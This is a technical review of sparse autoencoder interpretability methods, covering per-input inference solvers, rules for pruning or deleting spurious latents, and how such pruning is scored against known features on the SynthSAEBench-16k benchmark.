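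This takes far more computation than a single pass. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used 200 iterations when they evaluated codes for language models. Each iteration requires two dictionary products, so at the recommended size for SynthSAEBench, 200 iterations take about 1.3 billion multiplications per input, 400 times as many as the encoder.

### Results with a fixed dictionary

In an early test of this approach, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) kept the decoders of ReLU and Gated SAEs but computed new codes with gradient pursuit instead of the encoders, at several levels of sparsity. They measured how much of the language model's performance survived when the reconstruction replaced the original activation. Gradient pursuit did better than the encoders, and the gap was smaller for Gated SAEs. Like Gated SAEs, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs have thresholds, so better inference may help them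 less than the ReLU results suggest.

They also found that the best dictionary for a sparse code often came from an SAE trained to be less sparse. For codes with 10 active latents, a ReLU SAE trained with an L0 of about 100 had a better dictionary than one trained with an L0 near 10. This gives some support to training a permissive SAE and pruning its code afterwards. They warn that the pattern might be an artefact, because the many weak firings of ReLU SAEs inflate L0. They measured only reconstruction, so we can't tell from this test whether gradient pursuit activated the right latents.

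O'Neill and colleagues tested per-input optimisation on synthetic data, compressing 16 features, three of them present at a time, into eight dimensions. When they supplied the true dictionary, optimising the code for each input recovered the true strengths better than a trained SAE encoder or a larger neural network. When the methods had to learn their own dictionaries, optimising codes on the dictionary that an SAE had learned was about as accurate as using the SAE's encoder. Classical sparse coding, which also learned its dictionary through per-input optimisation, did more than 10% better.

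Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran a larger version of this comparison, with between 50 and 10,000 features. They compared each trained SAE's encoder with FISTA started from zero and FISTA started from the encoder's code, all on the same frozen dictionary. All three gave code correlations between about 0.15 and 0.4. When FISTA learned its own dictionary, the correlation reached 0.75 to 0.95, though it fell to about 0.3 with 10,000 features. With the true dictionary, it was nearly perfect at every size. They conclude that the dictionary is the main limitation and that better inference cannot make up for wrong directions.

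Their own results are more mixed than this conclusion suggests. Starting FISTA from the encoder's code made no difference after 100 iterations, as expected for a problem with a single best solution. But when they varied the penalty λ, FISTA on a frozen dictionary improved the correlation from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs with 5,000 features. They also report consistent gains in their appendix from changing only the inference method, especially on combinations of features absent from the training data.

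The TopK SAE for 100 features is the most informative case for pruning. Its directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, yet only about half of its firings were correct. FISTA on this dictionary reached a correlation of about 0.87 on new combinations of features. In another experiment of the same size, the TopK encoder's codes levelled off at about 0.35 to 0.45 on familiar combinations. The comparison is rough because the tests differed, but it suggests that better inference can help a lot once the dictionary is nearly right.

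The weaker SAEs in this study may also exaggerate the dictionary problem. In some settings, the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs activated about 90% of their latents, so they were barely sparse. Most of the SAEs had only 5,000 training samples, compared with 200 million in the standard SynthSAEBench setup. But when Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried up to 100,000 samples, the SAEs improved little or got worse, so a shortage of data is not the whole explanation.

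A different experiment shows an encoder error that no removal rule could fix. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained an SAE on three features in two dimensions, but left one possible pair of features out of the training data. A larger encoder recovered the training combinations almost perfectly, but it assigned every input with the missing pair to one of those combinations. A solver that starts afresh on each input doesn't have this bias. Leave-one-out refinement starts from the latents the encoder chose, so it can't add the ones the encoder missed.

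### The risk of fitting noise

The main objection to stronger solvers is that they may lower the error by using latents in ways unrelated to their features. One version of this objection is that a language model may be unable to use features that only an iterative search can find. O'Neill and colleagues reply that an activation is already the product of many layers of attention and feed-forward computation, and that restricting the encoder to a nearly linear map is too strict.

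They tested the worry that more powerful encoding makes latents harder to explain, using GPT-2 Small and about 17,000 latents per method. GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each of 500 latents from its strongest activations, and a second copy of GPT-4o used the explanation to predict which other passages would activate the latent. The median F1 of these predictions was about 0.6 for both an ordinary SAE and a dictionary trained with an iterative solver, and 0.83 for a dictionary trained with a larger neural network as its encoder. More powerful encoding therefore did not make the latents harder to explain. But the explanations came from strong activations, while a solver that fits noise could do most of its damage through weak ones. Each method also learned its own dictionary, so the test does not cover a solver added after training.

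The strongest evidence for the objection comes from SynthSAEBench, where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with a matching pursuit encoder. As superposition increased, these SAEs explained more of the variance in their inputs, but their F1 and MCC fell. If the SAEs had been finding the true features, all three measures should have moved together.

A rough calculation suggests why. If the residual is noise pointing in a random direction in 768 dimensions, a latent picked at random would explain about 0.13% of its squared length. The best of 4,096 random latents would explain about 1.7%, and the best 25 together roughly a quarter, even though none of them would correspond to a feature that is present. Halving the number of dimensions, which increases superposition, roughly doubles these shares. A solver that searches the whole dictionary for the best fit can therefore reduce the error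 with false firings, and more so when superposition is severe.

This also helps reconcile the result with the successes of O'Neill and colleagues and of Barin-Pacela and colleagues. In their tests with the true dictionary, every feature had its own direction and there was no added noise, so any residual came from errors in the code, and reducing it moved the code closer to the truth. On SynthSAEBench, much of the residual comes from features with no latent, and a good solver will use the wrong latents to fit them. If language models also have more features than their SAEs have latents, the benchmark is more realistic than those tests in this respect.

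However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of inference, because the matching pursuit SAEs also learned their dictionaries through matching pursuit. Their decoder directions could therefore have adapted to noise. With a frozen dictionary, a solver can lower F1 but cannot change MCC, which depends only on the decoder directions.

### Methods that can only remove latents

Leave-one-out refinement can only remove latents, so it has far fewer ways to fit noise than a solver that can choose from the whole dictionary. If the encoder activates 25 latents, refinement has about 34 million possible subsets, while a solver that can pick any 25 of 4,096 latents has about 10^65. Refinement also cannot add false firings, whereas matching pursuit can add them at every step.

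Noise can still affect which firings the rule keeps. The rule should remove false firings more reliably when they are caused by overlap with another active latent than when they are caused by a feature that has no latent. The false firings that remain will therefore tend to be those that help the reconstruction.

The rule can also lower F1 by removing correct firings. Suppose an encoder activates 30 latents, 20 of them correctly, and the rule removes 10. If all 10 are false, precision rises from 67% to 100% and recall doesn't change. If the 10 are random, precision stays at about 67% and the SAE loses about a third of its correct firings. A large number of removals therefore isn't enough to show that the rule works.

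Refitting the surviving strengths can fit a little of the noise. Fitting 25 fixed directions to random noise in 768 dimensions explains about 3% of it, while the best 25 directions from the whole dictionary could explain a quarter. The true figure for refitting would be somewhat higher than 3%, because the encoder chose its latents from an input that already contained the noise. Refitting can change F1 only if it sets a strength to zero, since otherwise the active set stays the same.

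This protection weakens as the encoder activates more latents. With hundreds active, the removal rule has more chance matches it could keep, and if the whole dictionary were active, the rule would again search all 4,096 latents. Above 768 active latents, the directions can no longer be linearly independent, so Couvreur and Bresler's guarantee for backward elimination no longer applies, even without noise. Lowering the encoder's threshold to recover missed features therefore brings back some of the risk that removal alone avoids.

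## When can a whole latent be deleted?

Deleting a latent means removing its encoder row, bias and decoder direction from the SAE, so that it can't fire on any input. Leave-one-out refinement instead zeroes latents separately for each input. Deletion suits a spurious latent, but if a latent tracks a real feature, even badly, deletion removes its correct firings along with the false ones.

In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, deleting one latent leaves the activations of all the others unchanged. The same is true of a BatchTopK SAE once it uses a fixed threshold. But a TopK SAE always keeps k latents, so on every input where the deleted latent was active, the next-highest latent takes its place. This replacement may itself be a false firing.

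Dead latents are easy to delete because they never fire, so removing them changes nothing. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, found that about 20% of latents were dead in standard ReLU SAEs with a dictionary of about 4,000. For latents that do fire, nobody can check directly whether they match a feature, because the true features of a language model are unknown. Selection rules have to rely on something measurable, such as how often a latent fires or whether it predicts a label.

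Individual weights can also be removed from an SAE, but this kind of pruning does not try to identify spurious latents. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) compressed two language models by setting half of their main weights to zero, and wanted to avoid training new SAEs for the compressed models. For the larger model, Gemma 2 2B, they set a quarter of the weights in existing SAEs to zero and judged these SAEs comparable to newly trained ones. The newly trained SAEs still explained more variance, for example 75% against 63% at the output of one feed-forward layer.

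### Fixed cut-offs

The simplest rules delete every latent that falls below a chosen value. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, used such rules on SAEs for GPT-2 Small before tracing how latents in one layer affect latents in later layers. Each SAE had 24,576 latents. They deleted a latent if it met any one of these conditions:

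- Its decoder direction had a length below 0.99.
- Its highest activation was below 1.
- It fired on fewer than one token in a million.

The length condition depends on how the SAEs were trained. An L1 penalty grows with activation strength, so training can lower the penalty by shrinking a latent's activations and lengthening its decoder direction to compensate. Ge and colleagues capped the length at 1 and reasoned that any latent useful for reconstruction should have grown to the cap, so a shorter one was probably not useful. The condition has no meaning for SAEs that fix every direction at length 1. It also fails for SAEs whose penalty multiplies each activation by the length of its direction, because lengthening the direction then doesn't lower the penalty.

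The activation condition removes latents that contribute little. Ge and colleagues scaled their inputs to a length of about 27.7, so a latent whose activation stays below 1 never adds more than 3.6% of that length to the reconstruction. They also found that such latents fired in unrelated situations and were hard to interpret. They chose the threshold of 1 empirically, and it would need adjusting for inputs on a different scale.

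The frequency condition removes latents that may be entirely accurate. Ge and colleagues report that latents this rare often respond to a specific token in a specific context, and they deleted them as too trivial to help explain how the model combines information. That reason doesn't show that the latents are spurious. A latent just below the cut-off could fire almost 1,000 times in the billion tokens they used for training, and every firing could be correct.

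After the deletions, they froze the encoder and trained the decoder further, along with a scale for each latent's activations. They did this mainly because the L1 penalty causes activation strengths to be underestimated, but they note that it may also repair damage from the pruning. They don't report how many latents they deleted or how the circuits would have looked without the deletions, so the effect of the cut-offs is unknown.

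Brzozowski and Chung propose a measure that could serve as another cut-off, although they did not test it as a deletion rule. Their alignment score is the dot product w_i · d_i of a latent's encoder row and its decoder direction. If an input gains an amount c of the direction d_i, the latent's pre-activation rises by c(w_i · d_i). It therefore rises by c when the alignment score is 1 and barely changes when the score is near 0, even though d_i is the direction that the latent writes into the reconstruction.

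In SAEs for three language models, the alignment scores formed two groups, one high and one near 0. Brzozowski and Chung conjecture that the poorly aligned latents are artefacts of training. In one SAE for a small Pythia model, the alignment score correlated at 0.65 with how closely a latent matched one in a larger SAE. It correlated at only 0.32 with how well a language model could explain the latent, so it accounts for about 10% of the variation. A cut-off on alignment would therefore delete some interpretable latents and keep some uninterpretable ones.

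### Selection with knockoffs

Among thousands of latents, some will match a label by chance. Model-X knockoffs, a statistical method, limit the share of chance matches among the latents selected. Enkhbayar used them in November 2025 to pick the 129 latents that he considered relevant to sentiment.

The method needs a null model, which describes how a latent would behave if it had no link of its own to the label. Enkhbayar treats the activations of the 512 tested latents as draws from a joint Gaussian distribution and samples an artificial knockoff for each latent. The knockoffs have the same variances and covariances as the latents they imitate, except that the covariance between a latent and its own knockoff is lower than the latent's variance by an amount s. The sampling does not use the labels, so a knockoff cannot add information about sentiment beyond what the latents provide.

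Next, he fits a logistic regression that predicts sentiment from all 1,024 variables, with an L1 penalty on the coefficients. The test statistic for latent j is

W_j = |β_j| − |β̃_j|

where β_j is the latent's coefficient and β̃_j is its knockoff's. A latent with no link of its own to the label should beat its knockoff about as often as it loses to it. The number of strongly negative values of W therefore gives an estimate of how many strongly positive values are due to chance. The selection threshold τ is the smallest t for which

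(1 + number of latents with W_j ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W_j ≥ t) ≤ q

Here q is the target false discovery rate, the expected share of selected latents that are chance matches. Enkhbayar set q to 0.1 and obtained a threshold of 0.158. Since 129 latents reached it, at most 11 can have had a value of −0.158 or lower. If the method's assumptions hold, about 13 of the 129 could be false discoveries on average.

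The guarantee's assumptions are doubtful here, because it requires knockoffs that match the full joint distribution of the latents, and Gaussian knockoffs match only the means and covariances. SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero, so their distribution is far from Gaussian. Strong correlations between latents also force s to be small. Each knockoff is then almost a copy of its latent, which makes it hard to distinguish the two by regression, even if the latent is relevant.

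Redundancy can also make relevant latents look irrelevant. In the model-X framework, a latent is null if it adds no information about the label beyond what the other latents provide. If two latents carry the same information about sentiment, each adds nothing given the other, so both can fail the test. Leave-one-out refinement can similarly remove both members of a duplicate pair.

So failing the test is a poor reason to delete a latent, even setting aside latents that track something other than sentiment. Passing it doesn't show that a latent is real either. Any direction that overlaps with the model's sentiment direction will predict sentiment to some extent, so a latent that mixes several features, or matches none exactly, can pass. Enkhbayar reports the classifier's accuracy only on its training data (77.4%) and leaves open whether latents selected for one task would also be selected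 for others.

The label itself may be a poor guide to which latents are spurious. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels et al. (2025) found a latent that separated human text from ChatGPT text with an AUC of 0.82. (AUC is the probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The latent fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation, and the AI texts in the dataset were more likely to end in a full stop. A knockoff test could rightly select this latent, because its link to the label holds throughout the dataset. The latent also seems to track a real property of the text, and is spurious only as evidence of who wrote it.

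The test is also limited as a way to clean a whole dictionary. Estimating the covariances requires more examples than latents, so Enkhbayar tested only the 512 latents with the highest average activation out of the SAE's 32,768, leaving 98% untested.

### Stability across training runs

Another way to look for spurious latents, which requires no labels, is to train another SAE from a different random seed. A latent that reflects the network and not an accident of training should appear again. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, examined this idea on a model that predicts protein structure. They paired the latents of one SAE with those of two others, so that each latent had at most one partner in each. They defined a latent's stability as the average absolute cosine similarity between its decoder direction and those of its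 two partners.

One study used stability to decide which latents to examine first, not to delete any. For each latent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw five stretches of protein and had to pick the one where the latent did not fire. A latent counted as interpretable if Claude was right at least half the time (chance is 20%). Of the 141 latents tested, 17 were interpretable, or one in 8.3. Seventeen latents had a stability of at least 0.5, and nine of those were interpretable, or one in 1.9. Filtering by stability cut the number of evaluations per interpretable latent about 4.4-fold (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 8.5).

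A simpler filter did at least as well. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and Jedryszek and Crook computed the share of each latent's firings that fell on the amino acid it fired on most often. The filter selected the 25 latents where this share was at least half, and 14 of them passed. That is one passing latent for every 1.8 evaluations, and the filter requires only one SAE.

The filter's success may partly reflect the habits of Claude, the judge. A rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted identified the odd stretch in 36.3% of trials, compared with 34.3% for Claude. The filter may therefore be better at predicting which latents are easy for Claude than at finding latents that matter biologically. The researchers also devised the filter after seeing results on the same 141 latents, so it still needs testing on new ones.

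Used as a deletion rule, the stability threshold would have removed eight of the 17 latents that passed, including four of the five that marked functional sites in proteins. One of these fires on a particular histidine in a motif found in kinases, a family of enzymes. It fired on only nine of the motif's 23 occurrences, but on nothing else in proteins that contained the motif. Jedryszek and Crook therefore caution against using stability as a hard exclusion rule.

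Accurate latents can be unstable because, when a network has more features than an SAE has latents, different training runs can learn different features. Suppose two SAEs for SynthSAEBench each had 4,096 perfect latents, covering a random quarter of the 16,384 features. Only about a quarter of the latents in one SAE would have a counterpart in the other, although none would be spurious. In practice, training favours common features because learning them reduces the loss more, so the unstable latents are likely to include many accurate ones for rare features.

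Low stability is also too common to justify deleting a latent. Brzozowski and Chung cite a finding by Paulo and Belrose that separate training runs of large SAEs may share as few as 30% of their latents. At that level of overlap, a strict stability rule would delete most of the dictionary.

High stability across training runs does not prove that a latent is correct. An SAE with too low an L0 mixes correlated features because doing so lowers its loss, whatever the random seed. Training runs can also agree because they start from similar weights. Brzozowski and Chung report that shared starting points explain the apparent stability of the archetypal SAE.

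### Deletion for a single task

Turning latents off for one task requires less evidence, because the researcher only has to show that they are irrelevant or harmful to that task. Marks and colleagues removed gender latents from their profession classifier with a method called SHIFT (sparse human-interpretable feature trimming). A person inspects the latents with the largest causal effect on the classifier, and SHIFT turns off those the person judges irrelevant to the task. It doesn't need examples that break the correlation between the unwanted attribute and the label, such as biographies of female professors, because the person's judgment supplies the information those examples would provide.

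SHIFT turns a latent off by subtracting its contribution, a_i d_i, from the model's activation, so a false firing can distort the activation. In the earlier example of two overlapping latents, the input (2, 0) contained only feature 1, but latent 2 fired falsely at 1.2. Subtracting latent 2's contribution changes the activation to (1.28, −0.96), which weakens feature 1 by more than a third. Applying leave-one-out refinement first would set latent 2 to zero on this input, so the subtraction would leave the activation unchanged.

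The spurious correlation removal (SCR) score turns this procedure into a test of the SAE. It is part of SAEBench, a suite of benchmarks for SAEs trained on language models, and it replaces the human judgement with an automatic ranking. The test zeroes the k latents with the strongest link to the unwanted attribute and measures how much the classifier improves:

SCR = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

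A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy on balanced data, A_abl is its accuracy with the chosen latents turned off, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained without the bias. A score of 0 means that turning off the latents did not change accuracy, and a score of 1 means that it raised accuracy to A_oracle. The score is negative if accuracy falls, which can happen when the latents also carry information about the label.

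Marks and colleagues chose their latents by hand, but as an example, their accuracies on profession give a score of (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86.

The test can also run in the opposite direction. According to Gupte and colleagues, the benchmark removes gender latents if the classifier is initially less accurate on profession than on gender. Otherwise, it removes profession latents and measures accuracy on gender. Because the latents removed in one version are needed in the other, a high SCR score, if reliable, shows that the SAE represents the two attributes with separate latents, not that the removed latents are spurious.

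Kantamneni and colleagues tried a similar edit on SAE probes, which are classifiers that take SAE latents as inputs. These probes often did worse than ordinary probes when the test data differed from the training data, for example when the test texts were in another language. One possible cause was that the SAE probes relied on latents that were only accidentally linked to the label.

Kantamneni and colleagues took three tasks on which SAE probes did badly and selected the eight latents that differed most between positive and negative training examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a description of each latent, and OpenAI's o1 model ranked the descriptions by relevance, placing latents that seemed spurious lower. The researchers then trained probes on only the top one to eight latents in this ranking.

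Cutting the probe from eight latents to one raised the AUC on the changed test data by 0.024 for a task about living rooms and by 0.052 for one about logical entailment. For the third task, recognising politicians among historical figures, the paper reports an increase of 0.077 but concludes that the task needs all eight latents, so the figure is probably a decrease. The two clear improvements were small compared with the accuracy lost because of the changed data.

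The living-room task shows why pruning helped so little. Its best latent had an AUC of 0.99 on the original English sentences but only 0.64 after Kantamneni and colleagues translated them into French. The latent fired on the English phrase "living room" but not on the French one. It had a relevant description and ranked first, but removing other latents cannot make it fire on the French phrase.

### Losing the only latent for a feature

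All of these rules can delete a latent that makes many mistakes but is the only one that tracks a real feature. Suppose that a feature is present on 100 of 10,000 inputs, and its only latent fires on 90 of them and on 210 inputs where the feature is absent. Only 30% of the latent's firings are correct, so these rules could delete it, which would lower the SAE's recall for this feature from 90% to zero. A per-input rule that removed 150 of the false firings and 10 of the correct ones would raise precision to 57% and keep recall at 80%.

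The leave-one-out score can show how much the reconstruction depends on such a latent. If the other activations stay fixed and the latent's direction has length 1, deleting the latent changes the squared error on input i by a_i(2s_i − a_i), and the total change is the sum over all inputs. If the latent in the example has an activation and a score of 4 on each correct firing, and an activation of 1 and a score of 0 on each false one, deletion adds 16 to the squared error for each of the 90 correct firings and subtracts 1 for each of the 210 false ones. The squared error rises by 1,230 in total, so the latent improves the reconstruction overall even though most of its firings are wrong.

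This calculation would detect some harmful deletions, but it can't reliably identify spurious latents, because latents that fit noise also lower the error. It can also underestimate the harm of deleting both members of a duplicate pair.

Latents that look like duplicates may not be interchangeable. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes two latents in an SAE for Pythia-160M whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74. One fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". In the paper's sample, the "the" latent fired 316 times and the possessive latent 57 times, but they fired on the same token only seven times. Zhang and Wang treat this as a fault, because the SAE has divided nearly the same direction between latents that respond to different contexts. But deleting the possessive latent as a near-duplicate would lose its activation on 50 tokens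 where the other latent did not fire.

Deleting the latents that are hardest to explain has a similar drawback. Zhang and Wang compared latents in several hundred SAEs by their average share of the total activation on an input. They gave a language model a written explanation of each latent and asked it to rank three texts by how strongly they activated the latent. The model ranked them correctly 61.8% of the time for the quarter of latents with the largest shares, and 64.1% of the time for the rest. This small difference suggests that deleting latents that people or models explain poorly would remove the latents that contribute most to the code slightly more often than the rest.

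## How is pruning scored when the true features are known?

The deletion rules for language-model SAEs rely on indirect signs because nobody knows a language model's true features. In a synthetic benchmark, researchers choose the features and build activations from them, so they can check every SAE firing against the true features. Bussmann's agents worked on SynthSAEBench-16k, the standard model in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark.

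### How SynthSAEBench-16k generates its data

Each of the model's 16,384 features is a fixed direction of length 1 in 768 dimensions. The directions start out random, and a short optimisation pushes them slightly further apart. To produce one activation, the generator takes four steps:

1. It picks which features could fire. A few features are common and most are rare, with base rates from 40% down to 0.05%. Weak random correlations make some features fire together more often than chance would.
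2. It applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees. A child feature can fire only if its parent does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and at most one child of the same parent can fire at a time.
3. It draws a strength for each remaining feature. The average strength falls from 5.0 for the most common feature to 4.0 for the rarest, and a child's strength scales with its parent's.
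4. It multiplies each direction by its strength, adds the results together and adds a small fixed bias.

The resulting vector has an average length of 28, which matches the activations at one layer of Pythia-160M.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that features in the benchmark overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. They concede that they had to guess the number of features, the strength of the correlations and the shape of the hierarchy, because nobody can measure these in a language model. Every feature is also a linear direction by construction, as SAEs assume. They therefore present the benchmark as a minimum requirement. An SAE design that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real model, and even one that succeeds may not.

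Training favours common features, so *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) assumes that an SAE of the recommended size, 4,096 latents, learns roughly the 4,096 most frequent features. According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, these account for about 25 of the 34 features on a typical input, which leaves about nine without a latent.

### The metrics

Explained variance measures reconstruction:

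R² = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / Var(x)

A perfect reconstruction has an explained variance of 1, but an accurate code should score lower on this benchmark. The nine features without latents have an average strength of about 4.4, so they contribute roughly 9 × 4.4² ≈ 174 to a squared length of about 28² = 784. An SAE with the right direction and strength for the other features would explain about 78% of the variance. Matching pursuit SAEs with 25 active latents explain 83.5%, probably by fitting noise. Removing false firings can therefore lower explained variance while making the code more accurate.

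MCC measures the dictionary. An algorithm pairs each latent with a different true feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and MCC is the average over the pairs:

MCC = (1/L) Σ |cosine similarity of latent j's decoder direction and its paired feature|

Here L is the number of latents. (When an SAE has more latents than there are features, the average runs over the features instead.)

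Precision, recall and F1 measure the firings. For each latent, the benchmark finds the true feature whose direction is most similar to the latent's decoder direction, and treats the latent as a detector of that feature. F1 is the harmonic mean of the latent's precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × correct firings / (all firings + all appearances)

The published score is the mean over all latents, so a latent for a rare feature counts as much as one for a common feature. A latent counts as firing whenever its activation is above zero. A stray activation of 0.01 therefore hurts the score as much as one of 5, and errors in the strength of a correct firing don't affect it.

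For example, suppose a feature is present on 100 inputs and its latent fires on 140, 95 of them correctly. Precision is 68%, recall is 95%, and F1 is 190/240, or 0.79. If a pruning rule then removes 38 false firings and two correct ones, the latent fires 100 times, 93 of them correctly. Precision and recall are now both 93%, and F1 rises to 0.93.

The second form of the formula also shows that removing a set of firings raises F1 if the share of correct ones among them is below half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.79, a pruning rule improves the score as long as fewer than about 40% of the firings it removes are correct. F1 can therefore rise even when a rule removes many genuine firings, so a report on a pruning method should give precision and recall separately.

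Leave-one-out refinement can change F1, L0 and explained variance, but not MCC, because the decoder directions stay fixed. Each latent also stays matched to the same feature, so any change in F1 comes only from changes in when the latents fire.

F1 and MCC can differ a great deal, so a near-perfect F1 doesn't mean that an SAE has recovered the features' directions. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* reports that a set of training changes produced an SAE with an F1 of 0.97 but an MCC of only 0.84. In the comments, Chanin describes training a 4,096-latent decoder on the true feature activations, in effect giving it a perfect encoder. Its MCC was still only about 0.87, probably because a decoder with too few latents blends features that occur together.

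F1 also doesn't penalize two latents for tracking the same feature, since both can score well. The benchmark separately reports uniqueness, which is the number of different features the latents match divided by the number of latents. Uniqueness is above 0.98 for JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs with 25 active latents but 0.83 for matching pursuit.

### Precision, recall and the number of active latents

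Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs with five random seeds each. The best was the Matryoshka SAE, which requires the first 128 latents to reconstruct the input by themselves, then the first 512, and so on up to the full dictionary. This encourages the early latents to learn general features.

| SAE design | F1 at L0 = 20 | F1 at L0 = 25 | MCC at L0 = 25 | Explained variance at L0 = 25 |
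|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.860 | 0.879 | 0.793 | 0.779 |
| JumpReLU | 0.824 | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.795 |
| BatchTopK | 0.818 | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.792 |
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 0.578 | 0.556 | 0.604 | 0.765 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.444 | 0.446 | 0.693 | 0.835 |

Explained variance would be misleading here. Matching pursuit has the best reconstruction but the worst F1, while the Matryoshka SAE ranks fourth on reconstruction and first on both measures of accuracy.

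The number of active latents (L0) has a large effect on F1, because a higher L0 raises recall but lowers precision. For BatchTopK, going from 25 active latents to 20 raises F1 by 0.09, while MCC hardly changes. Chanin found the same pattern across a wider range of SAEs. Past a certain L0, F1 falls for most designs while MCC stays high. Pruning should help most in this situation, because the dictionary is still good and the extra firings are what lower F1.

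An SAE works better with 20 active latents than with 25, even though about 25 of the most frequent features are present. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to feature absorption. When a child feature is present, its parent is always present too, so an SAE can build the parent's direction into the child's latent and leave the parent's latent off. It then needs fewer than 25 latents to reconstruct the features it has learned, and an L0 of 25 forces it to activate extra latents.

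Absorption can also cause leave-one-out refinement to remove correct firings. Suppose a parent feature and a child feature have perpendicular directions p and c, and both are present at strength 5. The child's latent has absorbed the parent, so its direction is 0.71p + 0.71c, and it fires at 7.07, which reconstructs the whole input. If the parent's latent also fires at 5, the reconstruction contains the parent twice and the residual is −5p. The parent's latent then scores −5 + 5 = 0, and the rule removes it for any τ of zero or more. Removing it makes the reconstruction exact but lowers the latent's recall, because the parent feature was present. An encoder that avoids absorption is therefore a better starting point for the rule.

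Any pruning method lowers L0 by removing latents, so a refined SAE could beat its unrefined version simply because the original had too many active latents. A fair comparison would use a baseline with the same L0 as the refined SAE, obtained either by raising the original SAE's global threshold or by training a new SAE. For BatchTopK, training at a lower L0 recovers 0.09 of F1 without any refinement.

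### The comparison with supervised probes

To see how well the features can be detected at all, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a logistic regression probe for each of the 4,096 most frequent features. A probe is a classifier that computes one weighted sum of the 768 activation values and compares it with a threshold. Unlike an SAE, it learns from correct labels. They used a sample of two million activations and held out a fifth for testing. The probes reached a mean F1 of 0.974, with precision of 0.980 and recall of 0.968.

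Their accuracy was 99.98%, but accuracy is not very informative for rare features. If 25 of 4,096 features are present on a typical input, the average feature is present on about 0.6% of inputs, and a detector that never fires is right 99.4% of the time. F1 is a stricter measure because it ignores the inputs on which the detector correctly does not fire.

The gap between the probes' 0.974 and the best SAE's 0.879 is partly due to the labels. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also gave the probes an advantage by trying 499 thresholds for each one on validation data and keeping the threshold with the best F1. They did not tune thresholds for the SAE latents, and counted any activation above zero as a firing. They do not report how the SAEs would score with each latent's threshold tuned in the same way. Some of the gap may come from poorly placed thresholds, which would be easy to correct after training.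 Chanin observes that a probe that takes latents as inputs can learn its own threshold for each latent, so extra weak firings do the probe little harm, although they lower F1.

*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* calls the probe score of 0.97 a ceiling. This is roughly right for an ordinary JumpReLU or BatchTopK SAE, because at inference each latent, like each probe, computes one weighted sum and applies one threshold. Even for these SAEs the ceiling is approximate, because the probes were not trained to maximise F1 directly.

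The 0.974 limit does not apply to leave-one-out refinement, because the rule's decision on a latent depends on the other active latents, and a single weighted sum with a fixed threshold cannot express that dependence. A refined SAE can therefore score above 0.974 even if the evaluation has no errors.

### What the reported 0.989 shows

Bussmann reported an F1 of 0.989 after refinement, but his comment does not give the same SAE's F1 before refinement, which is needed to judge the rule. It also omits τ, L0, the SAE's design and the number of random seeds. Comparing 0.989 with the published Matryoshka SAE's 0.879 would credit the rule with any gains the agents had made in training. Those gains could be large, since training changes and a modified encoder raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 in Chanin's experiment without leave-one-out refinement.

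The probe and SAE scores may also cover different features. The probe score is an average over the 4,096 most frequent features. The SAE's score is an average over whichever features its latents match, and these could be easier to detect, for example because their strengths vary less. Two latents could also match the same feature. Even a small effect from either would matter to the comparison, because the scores differ by only 0.015.

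The rule can't restore a missed feature, so refinement can't raise recall. A latent with an F1 of 0.989 must have a recall of at least 0.989/(2 − 0.989), or 97.8%, even if its precision is perfect. The same bound holds when F1 and recall are averaged over all latents. The encoder must therefore have caught about 98% of its features' appearances before refinement, slightly more than the 96.8% that the probes caught.

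The number of active latents also suggests that the agents used an encoder that fired too readily and relied on the rule to remove the excess activations. With an F1 this high, nearly all latents fire almost exactly when their features are present. If those are the 4,096 most frequent features, about 25 latents should be active on a typical input after refinement. Since the rule removed about a third of active latents, about 37 would have been active before. This estimate is rough because a few very common features account for a large part of L0 but have little effect on the mean F1.

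If so, roughly 12 of every 37 firings were false, and the rule removed nearly all of them and almost no correct ones. That would be a strong result for a rule with one adjustable number, but it requires a good encoder as well as the rule. Applying the rule to the published BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at several values of L0 would show how much the rule contributes by itself.

### Why the rule suits this benchmark

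A rough calculation shows why such a score is plausible on SynthSAEBench-16k. The average activation has length 28, and its component along an unrelated direction in 768 dimensions is typically about 28/√768, or 1.0. If a latent's encoder row is its feature's direction, the latent's reading is about 4.9 when the feature is present and varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1 when it is absent.

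Despite this gap, false firings can outnumber correct ones because the feature is present on only 0.6% of inputs. If the noise follows a normal distribution, a threshold halfway up, at 2.45, allows false firings on about 0.75% of inputs. A threshold of 3.5 removes most of these but misses about one in ten of the feature's appearances, which gives an F1 of about 0.92. The probes do better because they can learn weights that partly cancel the noise.

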